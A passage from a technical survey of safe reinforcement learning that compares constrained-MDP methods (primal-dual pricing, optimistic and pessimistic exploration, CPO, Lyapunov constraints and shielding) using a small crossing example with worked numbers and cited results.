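The ordinary price update uses only the integral part, the sum of past excesses, so the price takes a long time to fall after a long run of violations. The proportional part drops as soon as the cost does. The derivative part raises the price while the cost is still climbing, even before it exceeds the budget. These two parts dampen the swings of a learner that changes gradually, but the designer must tune three gains instead of one step size. A PID controller cannot settle the greedy learner in Version A, because no price makes that learner mix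 the two options in the right proportion.

### Two ways to count violations

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by having to learn. Let V* be the best expected return of any policy within the budget, V_k the expected return of the policy in episode k, and C_k its expected cost. Over K episodes, the signed totals are:

- regret: Σ (V* − V_k)
- violation: Σ (C_k − d)

The strong totals count only the positive part of each term, [x]⁺ = max(0, x):

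- strong regret: Σ [V* − V_k]⁺
- strong violation: Σ [C_k − d]⁺

With several constraints, the violation is the largest of their totals. Theorists ask whether a total grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, because if it does, its average per episode shrinks to zero.

If the agent alternates in Version A for 1,000 episodes, 500 of them exceed the threshold by 0.05 and 500 stay 0.05 below it. The signed violation is 0 and the strong violation is 25. Half the episodes earn 3 more than the optimum and half earn 3 less, so the signed regret is also 0, while the strong regret is 1,500. Both signed totals are what an agent would get by following the optimal policy in every episode, but the strong totals keep growing because this agent never improves.

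Müller and colleagues argue for the strong count by pointing out that if a vehicle hits a wall, driving too carefully in the next episode doesn't make up for the crash. The argument is persuasive when every episode has to meet the limit by itself, because different passengers ride in each one, or when training might stop at any point and the latest policy goes into use. It is less persuasive if the designer only cares about the total number of accidents. The alternating agent and an agent that tosses a fair coin in every episode both fall about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, although the coin-tossing agent has a strong violation of zero.

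A strong bound also limits how many episodes can be badly unsafe. If the strong violation is B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. A signed bound, by contrast, allows 500 risky episodes in a row if 500 cautious ones follow.

For the plain primal-dual algorithm, the bound on signed regret and violation grows with √K. Müller and colleagues proved a strong bound of order K^0.93 for their regularised version, the first sublinear one for an algorithm of this type. This guarantee is weak in practice because halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes under a K^0.93 bound, but only four times as many under a √K bound.

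The algorithm did better in simulation than the bound suggests. The researchers tried six settings for each algorithm and averaged five runs of the best one. The regularised version had lower strong regret and strong violation, while the plain version did better on the signed totals. However, the settings were hand-picked, and with the values from the proof, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

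### A price with two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, achieved √K for both strong regret and strong violation by using a Lagrange multiplier that doesn't accumulate across episodes. After each episode, the algorithm computes a deliberately low estimate of the current policy's cost. If even that estimate exceeds the budget, the multiplier for the next policy update is (H + 1)/ρ, and otherwise it is zero. H is the number of steps per episode, and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below all the thresholds. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step.

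The large penalty per unit of violation removes any gain from exceeding the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget by e, mixing it with the policy that has margin ρ brings it back within the budget and lowers its reward by at most H · e/ρ. The original policy can therefore earn at most H · e/ρ more than the best policy within the budget, so a penalty of H/ρ per unit is enough to cancel the advantage. The additional 1/ρ makes violations a net loss, which the proof uses to bound how much violation can occur.

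In Version A, dividing the rewards by 10 brings them into the required range and lowers the break-even penalty multiplier from 60 to 6. The margin ρ is 0.05 because "always long" has no risk, so the high multiplier is 2/0.05 = 40. Whenever the agent goes short more than half the time, this multiplier makes *short* worth −3 against 0.4 for *long*, which immediately pushes the policy back toward *long*. The multiplier drops to zero as soon as the agent is back within the limit. A policy that moves in small steps stays close to the right mixture, but a greedy learner would still jump between always long and always short.

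With probability close to 1, the totals satisfy:

- strong regret ≤ Õ( (H³ m/ρ) · X · √(A K) + H⁵ m/ρ )
- strong violation ≤ Õ( H³ m · X · √(A K) + H⁵ m )

Here m is the number of constraints, A is the number of actions, and X is the number of states, counting a state separately for each time step at which it can occur. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A small margin increases the regret bound but not the violation bound. The algorithm needs ρ as an input, which is hard to supply without knowing the model. Stradi and colleagues give no simulations, so it is unclear how the method performs at realistic numbers of episodes.

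### Optimism about everything

Yonathan Efroni and colleagues had already reached √K for both strong totals in 2020, without a price. Their approach keeps the linear program and fills in the unknown quantities with confidence intervals. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Estimate each reward, cost and transition probability by its average so far.
2. Put an interval around each estimate that shrinks as the agent gathers more data.
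3. Find the policy that would be best if every reward were at the top of its interval, every cost at the bottom, and the transition probabilities as favourable as their intervals allow.
4. Follow this policy for one episode and update the averages.

Optimistic exploration errs toward overrating actions because the agent will try an action it overrates, and the new data will correct the mistake. If the agent underrates an action, it might never try it again.

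When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the linear program's variables become x(s, a, s′), the frequency with which the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′ at each time step. If the agent estimates the chance of landing in s′ at 0.3 ± 0.1, the constraints keep x(s, a, s′) between 0.2 and 0.4 times the total frequency of taking a in s. These constraints are linear in x, so the program remains linear, and solving it gives both a policy and a transition model.

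This makes the program larger, with about H S² A unknowns for S states. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, considered it for a problem with 100 states, 3 actions and 4 steps. The program would have 120,000 unknowns and even more constraints, and they judged it intractable because the matrices would have at least 10¹⁰ entries. The agent would also have to solve a new program before every episode.

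Optimism about cost makes the early episodes unsafe. Stradi and colleagues use a cost interval with a half-width of √(4 ln(K X A m/δ)/n) after n tries, where δ is the allowed probability that some interval is wrong. For Version A with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the half-width falls to 0.05 only after about 24,000 tries of *short*. Until then, the interval still includes costs that meet the threshold, so the optimistic agent takes *short* every time and falls about 2,400 times. An ordinary 95% interval, which only has to hold at one moment, would be that narrow after about 140 tries. For this reason, implementations usually use narrower intervals, but these lack the formal guarantee.

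### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent can stay within the budget from the first episode if it uses the top of each cost interval instead of the bottom. Two tabular algorithms do this, OptPess-LP by Tao Liu and colleagues (2021) and DOPE by Archana Bura and colleagues (2022). Both use optimistic reward estimates to keep exploring, but only among policies that can already be shown to be safe.

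In Version A, suppose the agent knows that *long* never leads to a fall and correctly estimates the fall probability of *short* at 0.10. The next table shows how often each kind of agent chooses *short* as the interval shrinks, with the true risk in brackets.

| Interval for the fall probability | Optimistic about cost | Pessimistic about cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no data) | 100% (0.100) | 5% (0.005) |
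| 0 to 0.20 | 100% (0.100) | 25% (0.025) |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 100% (0.100) | 33% (0.033) |
| 0.09 to 0.11 | 56% (0.056) | 45% (0.045) |

The pessimistic agent approaches the correct 50% from below. It can start exploring without any data on *short*, because taking *short* 5% of the time meets the threshold even if every attempt ends in a fall. But at first it earns only 4.3 per episode, and it learns slowly because it tries *short* just once in 20 episodes.

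This depends on knowing that *long* is safe. Without that knowledge, the upper limit for both options would be 1, and no policy would pass the pessimistic test. OptPess-LP and DOPE therefore start with a policy that the designer knows is strictly safe, and run it until the intervals are narrow enough for the program to have a solution.

DOPE's program, as Kitamura and colleagues present it, maximises the reward plus a bonus over all policies and all transition models within the intervals. It subtracts a penalty from the safety signal, and the penalty grows with the uncertainty about each state and action. The penalty has to be large enough to offset the choice of the most favourable model, which would otherwise make the constraint too easy to meet.

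This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. "Zero violation" in this literature refers to that expected cost, so individual episodes can still go wrong. For example, the half-and-half policy in Version A has zero violation but falls in 5% of episodes.

The safe policy's margin ξ, the amount by which its expected cost stays below the budget, determines how much reward the agent gives up. Suppose the agent's upper estimate of the optimal policy's cost exceeds the budget by u. The agent can stay within the budget by mixing in the safe policy with a share of at least u/(ξ + u), if the safe policy's cost is known exactly. With u = 0.01, that share is about 17% for a margin of 0.05 and 50% for a margin of 0.01. Because u shrinks over time, summing the losses over all K episodes gives a regret of order √K/ξ.

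For tabular problems, Kitamura and colleagues report the following bound from Kihyun Yu and colleagues (2024):

regret ≤ Õ( (1/ξ) · √(S² A H⁵ K) + 1/ξ² )

The last term shows only the dependence on ξ. If the margin ξ is ten times smaller, the term that grows with K becomes ten times larger and the last term a hundred times larger. The last term is unavoidable because even one-step problems have a lower bound of order 1/ξ². Nobody has shown whether the factor 1/ξ in front of √K is necessary, but it appears in the bounds of all existing algorithms that guarantee safety throughout learning.

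### Zero violation with too many states for a table

Kitamura and colleagues extend the zero-violation guarantee to problems with too many states for the linear program. They assume that every state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features, and that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The agent can then apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features. They also assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and has a safe policy with margin ξ, that there is only one constraint, and that every episode starts in the same state.

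Their algorithm goes back to a price but chooses it afresh before each episode. An ordinary primal-dual method changes the price in small steps, so it may run an unsafe policy many times before the price is high enough. This algorithm proceeds differently:

1. Compute a softmax policy for the highest allowed price, using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost.
2. If even this policy fails the pessimistic safety test, run the known safe policy for this episode.
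3. Otherwise, compute the policy for a price of zero, and run it if it passes the test.
4. If it fails, repeatedly halve the range of prices to find a low price whose policy passes, and run that policy.

The search takes about H rounds, and its computing cost doesn't depend on the number of states. The softmax is important here because it makes the policy change continuously with the price, so a small change in price cannot turn a safe policy into a very unsafe one. With probability close to 1, every episode stays within the budget, and the regret is at most:

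Õ( H² √(d³ K) + d³ H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ) · √(d⁵ K) )

The first term is the regret that exploration causes even without a constraint. The second comes from episodes that use the safe policy, and the number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with K. The third comes from using pessimistic estimates of cost.

The researchers tested the algorithm on random tabular problems with 5 states and 3 actions, a media-streaming task with 6 states, and random linear problems with 100 states and 5 features. All episodes had four steps, and results were averaged over 10 runs. The algorithm never violated the constraint. DOPE, tested only on the two smaller problems, had no violations either. An earlier linear method by Arnob Ghosh and colleagues, which uses optimistic cost estimates, violated the constraint throughout. The new algorithm stopped using its safe policy after about 10,000 episodes.

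These results are better evidence for the design than for the theorem. The team set the sizes of the bonuses and penalties by hand and kept them small for numerical stability, so the proof doesn't cover the exact algorithms they ran. Ten thousand episodes is also a long time to rely on the safe policy for tasks that last four steps.

### Limits on each decision

A budget for the whole episode lets a low-cost step offset a high-cost one. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, instead limit the average cost of every decision to a threshold τ (unrelated to the regularisation weight above). An action is safe if its own average cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to has a safe action.

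In the crossing example, a limit of 0.05 per decision rules out *short* in Version A, so the best policy earns 4 instead of 7. In Version B, a limit of 0.10 per decision allows the agent to go short at both crossings, even though this makes its risk for the episode 0.19.

Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE) assumes a tabular setting, a known threshold τ, and the existence of a safe policy from the starting state. The agent doesn't need to know that policy, but in exchange the method does not guarantee zero violations. Before each episode, SVAE works backwards from the last step and keeps an action if the low end of its cost interval is at most τ and every next state seen so far has at least one remaining action. It then plans optimistically about reward among the actions it kept.

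The bonuses for this planning shrink faster where rewards and future values vary little. Zuo and colleagues don't apply this to costs, because an action with a rare but high cost can show no variation until that cost first occurs.

With S states, A actions and H steps, the bounds over K episodes are:

- signed regret ≤ Õ( √(S A H · min{V_Σ, K · Var*}) + S √(A H³ · min{K, C}) + S² A H² )
- step-wise violation ≤ Õ( H √(S A K) + S² A H² )

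The violation is the sum of all positive excesses over τ, so steps below τ do not offset steps above it. Var* is the largest variance of the return under any safe policy. V_Σ is the total variance the agent encounters, counting each episode only until its first unsafe action. C measures how hard it is to identify unsafe actions. An action whose average cost exceeds τ by Δ contributes 1/Δ² to C, so *short* contributes 400 in Version A with a limit of 0.05. If an action is unsafe only because it sometimes leads to a state with no safe action, it contributes that state's difficulty divided by the probability of reaching the state.

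Safety constraints can make learning easier as well as harder, according to the regret bound. A constraint that removes the unpredictable routes reduces Var*, and if safe policies have no variance at all, the regret grows only with powers of log K. The agent still has to find out which routes are unsafe. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes both the variance and the difficulty C, so in general no algorithm can avoid depending on either. If every unsafe cost exceeds τ by at least Δ, the violation bound improves to Õ(S A H/Δ + S² A H²), which also grows only with powers of log K.

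SVAE ran for 10,000 episodes on a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, 20 steps per episode and τ = 0.6. Moves that could cross a boundary had average costs of 0.7 to 0.85, and the other moves cost at most 0.3. The results are averages over eight grids with five runs each. SUCBVI is an earlier method with the same safety filter but a different planning rule, while MVP-V ignores the constraint.

| Method | Strong regret | Step-wise violation |
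|---|---|---|
| SVAE | 1,428 | 1,426 |
| SUCBVI | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V | 34,020 | 2,816 |
| MVP-V with the safety filter | 46,756 | 3,005 |

SVAE had 45% less strong regret than SUCBVI but only 8% less violation. The small difference in violation is plausible because they share a filter. Adding the filter to MVP-V increased both its strong regret and its violation, so a filter learned from data doesn't help every planner. SVAE's expected violation per episode fell from 0.383 in the first 500 episodes to 0.047 in the last 500. In those last episodes it still earned slightly more than the best safe policy, 10.55 against 10.48, because it had not eliminated every unsafe action. Its signed regret was −2,406, since signed regret gives an agent credit for extra reward earned by violating the constraints. The researchers had scaled the exploration bonuses down to 0.0003 of their theoretical size,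 after tuning them on separate grids.

A smaller experiment isolated the problem of rare dead ends. One of two actions earned more but led with probability p to a state where every action was unsafe. When p was 0.05 instead of 0.40, the agent took that action 932 times instead of 117 before ruling it out. It visited the dead end 46.5 times on average in both cases, because it needed the same number of observations there.

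Working backwards from states with no safe action was essential. In a five-step task, the agent could discover that a state three steps along had no safe action. After that, SVAE never entered that branch again, and its total violation was 12. A version that used only each action's own cost returned to the branch about 9,900 times and had a total violation of 1,994.

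## Constrained policy optimisation and Lyapunov constraints

A primal-dual agent increases the penalty for harm only after it has exceeded the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and the Lyapunov method instead estimate the expected cost of a new policy before the agent follows it. CPO keeps each policy change small because its estimates are inaccurate for large ones. The Lyapunov method turns the budget into a separate limit for each state.

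### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed CPO, presented in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, for policies with adjustable parameters. For a tabular agent with a softmax policy, the parameters are the logits (the inputs to the softmax), one for each state-action pair. For a small network, they are the weights that produce the logits.

The method compares actions by their advantages. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same difference for expected cost. Suppose the agent in Version A of the crossing goes short 48% of the time. It earns 6.88 on average, so *short* has an advantage of 3.12 and *long* has one of −2.88. Its expected cost is 0.048 falls, so the cost advantage is 0.052 for *short* and −0.048 for *long*.

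The advantages under the current policy π determine the return J of any new policy π′ exactly:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_s x′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A(s, a)

Here x′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. The agent has not run that policy yet, so CPO uses the visits under the current policy instead. It estimates the new cost in the same way.

Version B shows the error this causes. Suppose the agent currently goes short and then long, and considers going long and then short. The new policy has a risk of 0.10, but CPO would estimate it at 0.09 because the agent reaches the second crossing only 90% of the time under the current policy. The error is tiny for small policy changes. If the probability of going short changes by only 0.01 at each crossing, the estimate is off by 0.000001.

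### How CPO computes an update

CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move. It measures the policy's change in each state by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_a π′(a | s) log( π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ), and averages this over the states that the current policy visits. The average must not exceed a small number δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

Even with this limit, the exact problem is hard to solve for a network, so CPO approximates it. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the estimated return, b the gradient of the estimated cost, and c the current expected cost minus the budget. H is a matrix that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. CPO then solves:

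- maximise gᵀΔ
- subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0
- and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The solution has the form Δ = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. The multiplier ν is the price per unit of cost, and λ sets the length of the step. CPO finds both by maximising the dual function:

−(g − νb)ᵀH⁻¹(g − νb)/(2λ) + νc − λδ

With one constraint, the dual problem has only two unknowns, however many parameters the policy has, and Achiam and colleagues solve it in closed form. Their solution omits the factor of ½ in the trust-region constraint, so a programmer has to replace δ with 2δ in the solution to get the same limit.

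For a tabular softmax, the update simplifies to adding (A(s, a) − ν A_C(s, a))/λ to each logit, up to a constant that λ can absorb. An action becomes more likely relative to another in the same state if its value of A(s, a) − ν A_C(s, a) is higher. This form also avoids inverting H, which has no inverse because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, the programmer would have to fix one logit per state or add a small correction to H.

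A full round of CPO has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the advantages, the expected cost, the gradients and H.
3. Solve the approximate problem for a proposed step. If no step inside the trust region meets the budget, propose a recovery step that only lowers the cost.
4. Shorten the proposed step until the estimated cost and the KL divergence meet their limits. This is the line search.

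The recovery step is −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b. It goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces the cost fastest, regardless of its effect on the reward.

### One update on the crossing

In Version A, the policy depends only on the difference between the two logits. When the agent goes short with probability 0.48, this difference is −0.0800. Increasing it by a small amount z raises the probability of *short* by about 0.2496z, because the slope of the two-action softmax at this point is 0.48 × 0.52. The estimated reward therefore rises by 1.498z and the cost by 0.02496z.

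With δ = 0.01, the trust region allows a step of √(0.02/0.2496), or 0.283. But the agent is only 0.002 below the budget, so the cost constraint allows a step of 0.002/0.02496, or 0.080. CPO proposes the smaller step. The logit difference becomes 0.00009, and the agent goes short with probability 0.50002.

The risk is 0.000002 above the budget because CPO treated the softmax curve as a straight line. A strict line search would therefore reject the step. If it then multiplied the step by 0.8, the agent would go short 49.6% of the time. A line search with a small tolerance would accept the full step.

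The multiplier ν is 1.498/0.02496 = 60, the break-even penalty per fall from the linear program. A primal-dual agent needs many episodes to reach that value, while CPO computes it immediately from the two gradients. The general formula for Δ becomes 0/0 here, because *short* and *long* are equally good at that penalty and the trust region isn't limiting the step. A program has to handle this case separately by taking the step size from the cost constraint.

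Other starting points lead to different kinds of updates:

| Probability of short before | Kind of update | Change in logit difference | Probability after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | limited by the trust region | +0.309 | 0.368 | 0.037 |
| 0.48 | limited by the budget | +0.080 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | recovery | −0.289 | 0.529 | 0.053 |

After the recovery step in the last row, a normal update can bring the agent back within the budget. An agent that starts by going short 99% of the time needs eight recovery steps and one normal update. The trust region slows the repair of an unsafe policy as much as it slows a safe policy from becoming unsafe, so a cautious starting policy is useful even though CPO does not require one.

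### What the safety bound is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the budget d when CPO solves its trust-region problem exactly:

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage under the new policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy has an expected discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out no policy. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the possible excess about 5,600 times ε, and budgets between 0.1 and 10.

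The large numbers come mainly from the factor (1 − γ)², which accounts for how a small change early in an episode can lead the agent into worse states for the rest of it. Another version of the update adds a penalty for KL divergence to the estimated cost, which guarantees that every policy stays within the budget if the first one does. Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice. With the values above, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to limit the excess to 0.01.

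CPO can perform well even when the bound is this loose. Version A has only one state, so the estimated cost of a new policy is exact apart from sampling error. With many states, the trust region protects less well because it limits only the KL divergence averaged over the agent's steps. If the agent spends 0.1% of its steps in some state, the KL divergence there can reach 10 without breaking a limit of 0.01 on the average. The new policy may then act very differently in that state, and if it also visits the state more often, the cost estimate will not account for the extra visits.

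### What sampling adds

A learning agent also has to estimate its cost from a limited number of episodes. In Version A, 1,000 episodes at a probability of 0.48 produce 48 falls on average, but the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.0068, more than three times the remaining margin of 0.002.

About 13% of such batches contain 40 falls or fewer. Suppose the agent chose *short* 480 times and fell 40 times. It would estimate its current risk at 0.040 and conclude that the budget allows a step of 0.48. The trust region would limit the step to 0.283, so the agent would choose *short* 55% of the time, with a true risk of 0.055. With 56 falls, the agent would reduce the probability of *short* to 43% even though its policy was already safe. The line search cannot correct either mistake, because it uses the same batch.

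The trust region keeps the damage from one unlucky batch small here, but reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 46,000 episodes per update.

Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by increasing the cost. In most of their experiments, they trained a small network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps and added this probability to the cost, so that the agent is penalised for approaching danger as well as for reaching it. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without it. In Version A there is no advance sign of a fall, so the designer would have to lower the budget instead.

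### How CPO has performed

The original CPO experiments used simulated robots with continuous actions, so they are only indirect evidence about small discrete agents. The robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but often overshot or overcorrected before then. Results with a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its size. For a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

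Researchers still compare new methods with CPO, as in *CSPO* (2026). On the operations research problems in *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), the three most stable algorithms were CPO, FOCOPS, and the trust-region method TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Because the comparison included DDPG, which outputs continuous actions, it is weak evidence about agents that choose from a short list of actions.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* introduced FOCOPS, which first finds the best constrained update without regard to the policy's parameters, then finds parameters that reproduce it. A tabular softmax with separate logits for each state can represent any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the second step should cause no approximation error in the tabular case.

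### A limit for each state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a trust region. They start from a baseline policy π_B that already meets the budget, and give each state s an allowance L(s) for the cost from that point until the end of the episode. This function L is a Lyapunov function if it is never negative, is zero once the episode has ended, is at most d in the starting state, and satisfies the following inequality in every other state when π is the baseline:

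Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The inequality requires the cost of the present step plus the expected allowance in the next state to be at most the present allowance. Any policy that satisfies it in every state also meets the budget, because the expected allowance falls by at least the expected cost of each step. The expected cost of the whole episode is therefore at most L(start), which is at most d. This lets the agent choose its action probabilities separately in each state and still keep to a limit on the whole episode. The new policy can differ greatly from the baseline, and the condition also applies in states that the baseline rarely visits.

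The simplest allowance is the baseline's own expected future cost, but this leaves any unused budget unspent. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra amount e(s) each time the baseline visits a state:

L(s) = expected total of c + e from state s under π_B

The expected total of the extra amounts e over an episode must not exceed the spare budget, which is d minus the baseline's expected cost. If e is the same in every state, it equals the spare budget divided by the expected episode length. Chow and colleagues also use a linear program to choose the e with the largest sum over all states, which puts the whole spare budget on the state that the baseline visits least.

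Safe policy iteration then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected future cost and its spare budget.
2. Choose the extra amounts and compute L.
3. Compute the Q-values for reward under the current policy.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected Q-value that satisfy the inequality, and use the result as the next baseline.

Step 4 is a small linear program with one unknown per action. Writing Q_L(s, a) for c(s, a) + e(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′), its safety constraint is:

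Σ_a ( π(a | s) − π_B(a | s) ) Q_L(s, a) ≤ e(s)

The new policy can use at most e(s) more than the baseline in each state. The small linear program for each state may need to mix two actions, so safe policy iteration can produce a policy that randomises in every state, whereas the full linear program's policy randomises in just one.

Every new policy meets the budget if the previous one did, and its expected reward is never lower than the previous policy's. These guarantees require an exact model, and the proof that the policies converge also requires small regularisation terms in both optimisation steps.

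### Safe but stuck

In Version A, with "always long" as the baseline, each choice of *short* counts as 0.1 expected falls against a spare budget of 0.05. The inequality is therefore 0.1 π(short) ≤ 0.05, and the agent reaches the optimum in a single update by choosing *short* half the time.

Version B is harder because the agent must divide a spare budget of 0.10 between two crossings. "Always long" visits each crossing once, so the linear program for e has a tie and could put the whole amount on either. The agent could also divide it equally.

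| Spare budget goes to | Short at first crossing | Short at second crossing | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second crossing | 0% | 100% | 14.0 | 0.10 |
| both equally | 53% | 50% | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| first crossing | 100% | 0% | 13.6 | 0.10 |

Only the first row is optimal, but the agent stays with whichever policy it reaches first. Once the budget is used up, the extra amounts are zero, and no state can take on more risk. The agent could earn more by moving risk from the first crossing to the second, but the limits on individual states do not allow this coordinated change.

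Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one when e has a particular form and the baseline is close enough to the optimum. For their grid world, which has a budget of 5 and a limit of 200 steps, the baseline's action probabilities can differ from the optimal ones by at most 0.00006 in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. A baseline that close would hardly need improving. For the practical algorithms, Chow and colleagues claim only that they often return near-optimal policies.

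### Learning without a model

Safe Q-learning replaces the exact calculations with three learned functions, which estimate future reward, future cost and the remaining length of the episode. Chow and colleagues use neural networks, but a tabular agent could store three tables. The extra amount e is the same in every state:

e = (d − estimated cost from the start) / (estimated episode length from the start)

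Q_L is the estimated future cost plus e times the remaining length. The agent then solves the small linear program for the states in a batch of stored experience, and trains a policy network to copy the resulting action probabilities. When it updates the reward estimates, it uses these safe probabilities to value the next state. Ordinary Q-learning would use the action with the highest Q-value, so its estimates would include rewards that the agent isn't allowed to pursue.

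If there are many actions, Chow and colleagues replace the linear program with a softmax of (Q − λ(s) Q_L)/τ, where τ is a small temperature. This resembles the penalised objective from primal-dual learning, except that each state has its own penalty weight λ(s), which a one-dimensional search can find.

The safety guarantee does not hold for learned estimates. If the agent underestimates its future cost, it will overestimate its remaining budget. The method also needs a feasible starting policy. A designer who knows the model can get one by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises cost alone. Without a model, the agent has to learn such a policy by acting, and may exceed the budget while doing so. CPO can start from an unsafe policy because it has a recovery step.

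### The grid-world results

Chow and colleagues tested both versions on a 25 × 25 grid with 625 states. The agent could move in four directions, and with probability 0.05 it moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. Each move reduced the reward by 1, and reaching the destination earned 1,000. Each step on an obstacle added 1 to the safety cost. In the standard setting, obstacles covered 30% of the grid and the safety budget was 5. The researchers averaged the results over 20 trials.

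In the first experiment, the algorithms had the exact model, and the share of obstacles ranged from 0 to 50%. Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and earned a high reward at every density. Safe value iteration, a variant that does not fully evaluate each policy, also stayed within the budget but earned less when there were many obstacles. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to violate the constraint as the obstacles increased.

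Simpler methods that impose a fixed limit on every step were safe but barely improved on the most cautious policy. With a budget of 5 and at most 200 steps, one of them limits the expected cost of each step to 0.025. This limit almost always prevents the agent from deliberately stepping onto an obstacle, although the budget allows it to cross several.

On a larger 60 × 60 grid, safe policy iteration took 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each, or roughly 25 minutes. Solving the whole problem as a linear program took more than two and a half hours but returned the optimal policy. The extra two hours may well be worthwhile if the designer only has to solve the problem once.

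In the second experiment, the agents learned without a model. They received either their position or an image of the map, and the budget was 1 or 5. Safe Q-learning and a related policy-improvement method achieved good returns, in some cases similar to those of unconstrained agents. Agents using these methods started from a randomised policy, so their early episodes were not necessarily safe, but once an agent found a safe policy, its later policies also stayed within the budget. Agents with a fixed Lagrange multiplier often had lower returns and were more likely to violate the constraint during training, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. Learning the multiplier by gradient ascent did not improve the results.

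These results support using the Lyapunov method to stay safe during training in a small discrete environment, but the comparison did not include CPO. A fixed multiplier is also a weak baseline when the optimal policy has to randomise.

The same group later moved to continuous actions, starting with *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019). *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes two versions of this extension. One adjusts the policy's parameters until they satisfy the Lyapunov constraint, which would also work for a softmax over finite actions. The other moves each action to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which does not work for most finite action sets.

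## Shields that rule out bad states altogether

The methods above keep expected harm within a limit, but individual episodes can still end badly. When a single bad outcome is unacceptable, a designer can work out before training which actions could eventually leave the agent unable to avoid a bad state. A shield then blocks those actions at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took this idea from reactive systems (programs that respond continually to inputs) and applied it to learning agents. Its shields can mask or replace actions, and both versions use the same computation.

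That computation needs a safety rule and a model of what the environment can do. It uses no rewards and no probabilities.

### From a written rule to an automaton

Designers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step, X p means that p holds at the next step, F p means that p holds eventually, and p U q means that p holds until q does. For example, "the car never passes the wall" becomes G(d ≥ 0), where d is the distance to the wall.

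LTL can also express rules about past events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often:

G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) )

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching rule applies to opening, so every new setting lasts at least three seconds. The tank must also never overflow or run dry.

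These are all safety properties, meaning any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive.

Standard algorithms translate a safety formula into a finite automaton. The automaton reads one observation and one action per step, tracks what the rule depends on, and enters an error state when the rule is violated. For the valve rule, it must track the current setting and whether that setting has lasted one, two, or at least three seconds. Once the valve has switched, this takes six states plus the error state. For G(d ≥ 0), one state plus the error state is enough.

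### The product and the game

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that lists which observations can follow each action, because the rule automaton doesn't describe how water behaves. For the tank, the abstraction gives an inflow of between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, an outflow of between 0 and 1, and a capacity of 100 litres. It can leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

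The next step is to run both automata side by side. Each state of this product pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. For the tank, the product has 602 states.

The product then defines a two-player game. The agent chooses actions, and an opponent chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction permits. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever reaches its error state. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

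The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can always avoid losing, whatever the opponent does. An action is in a state's safe action set if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

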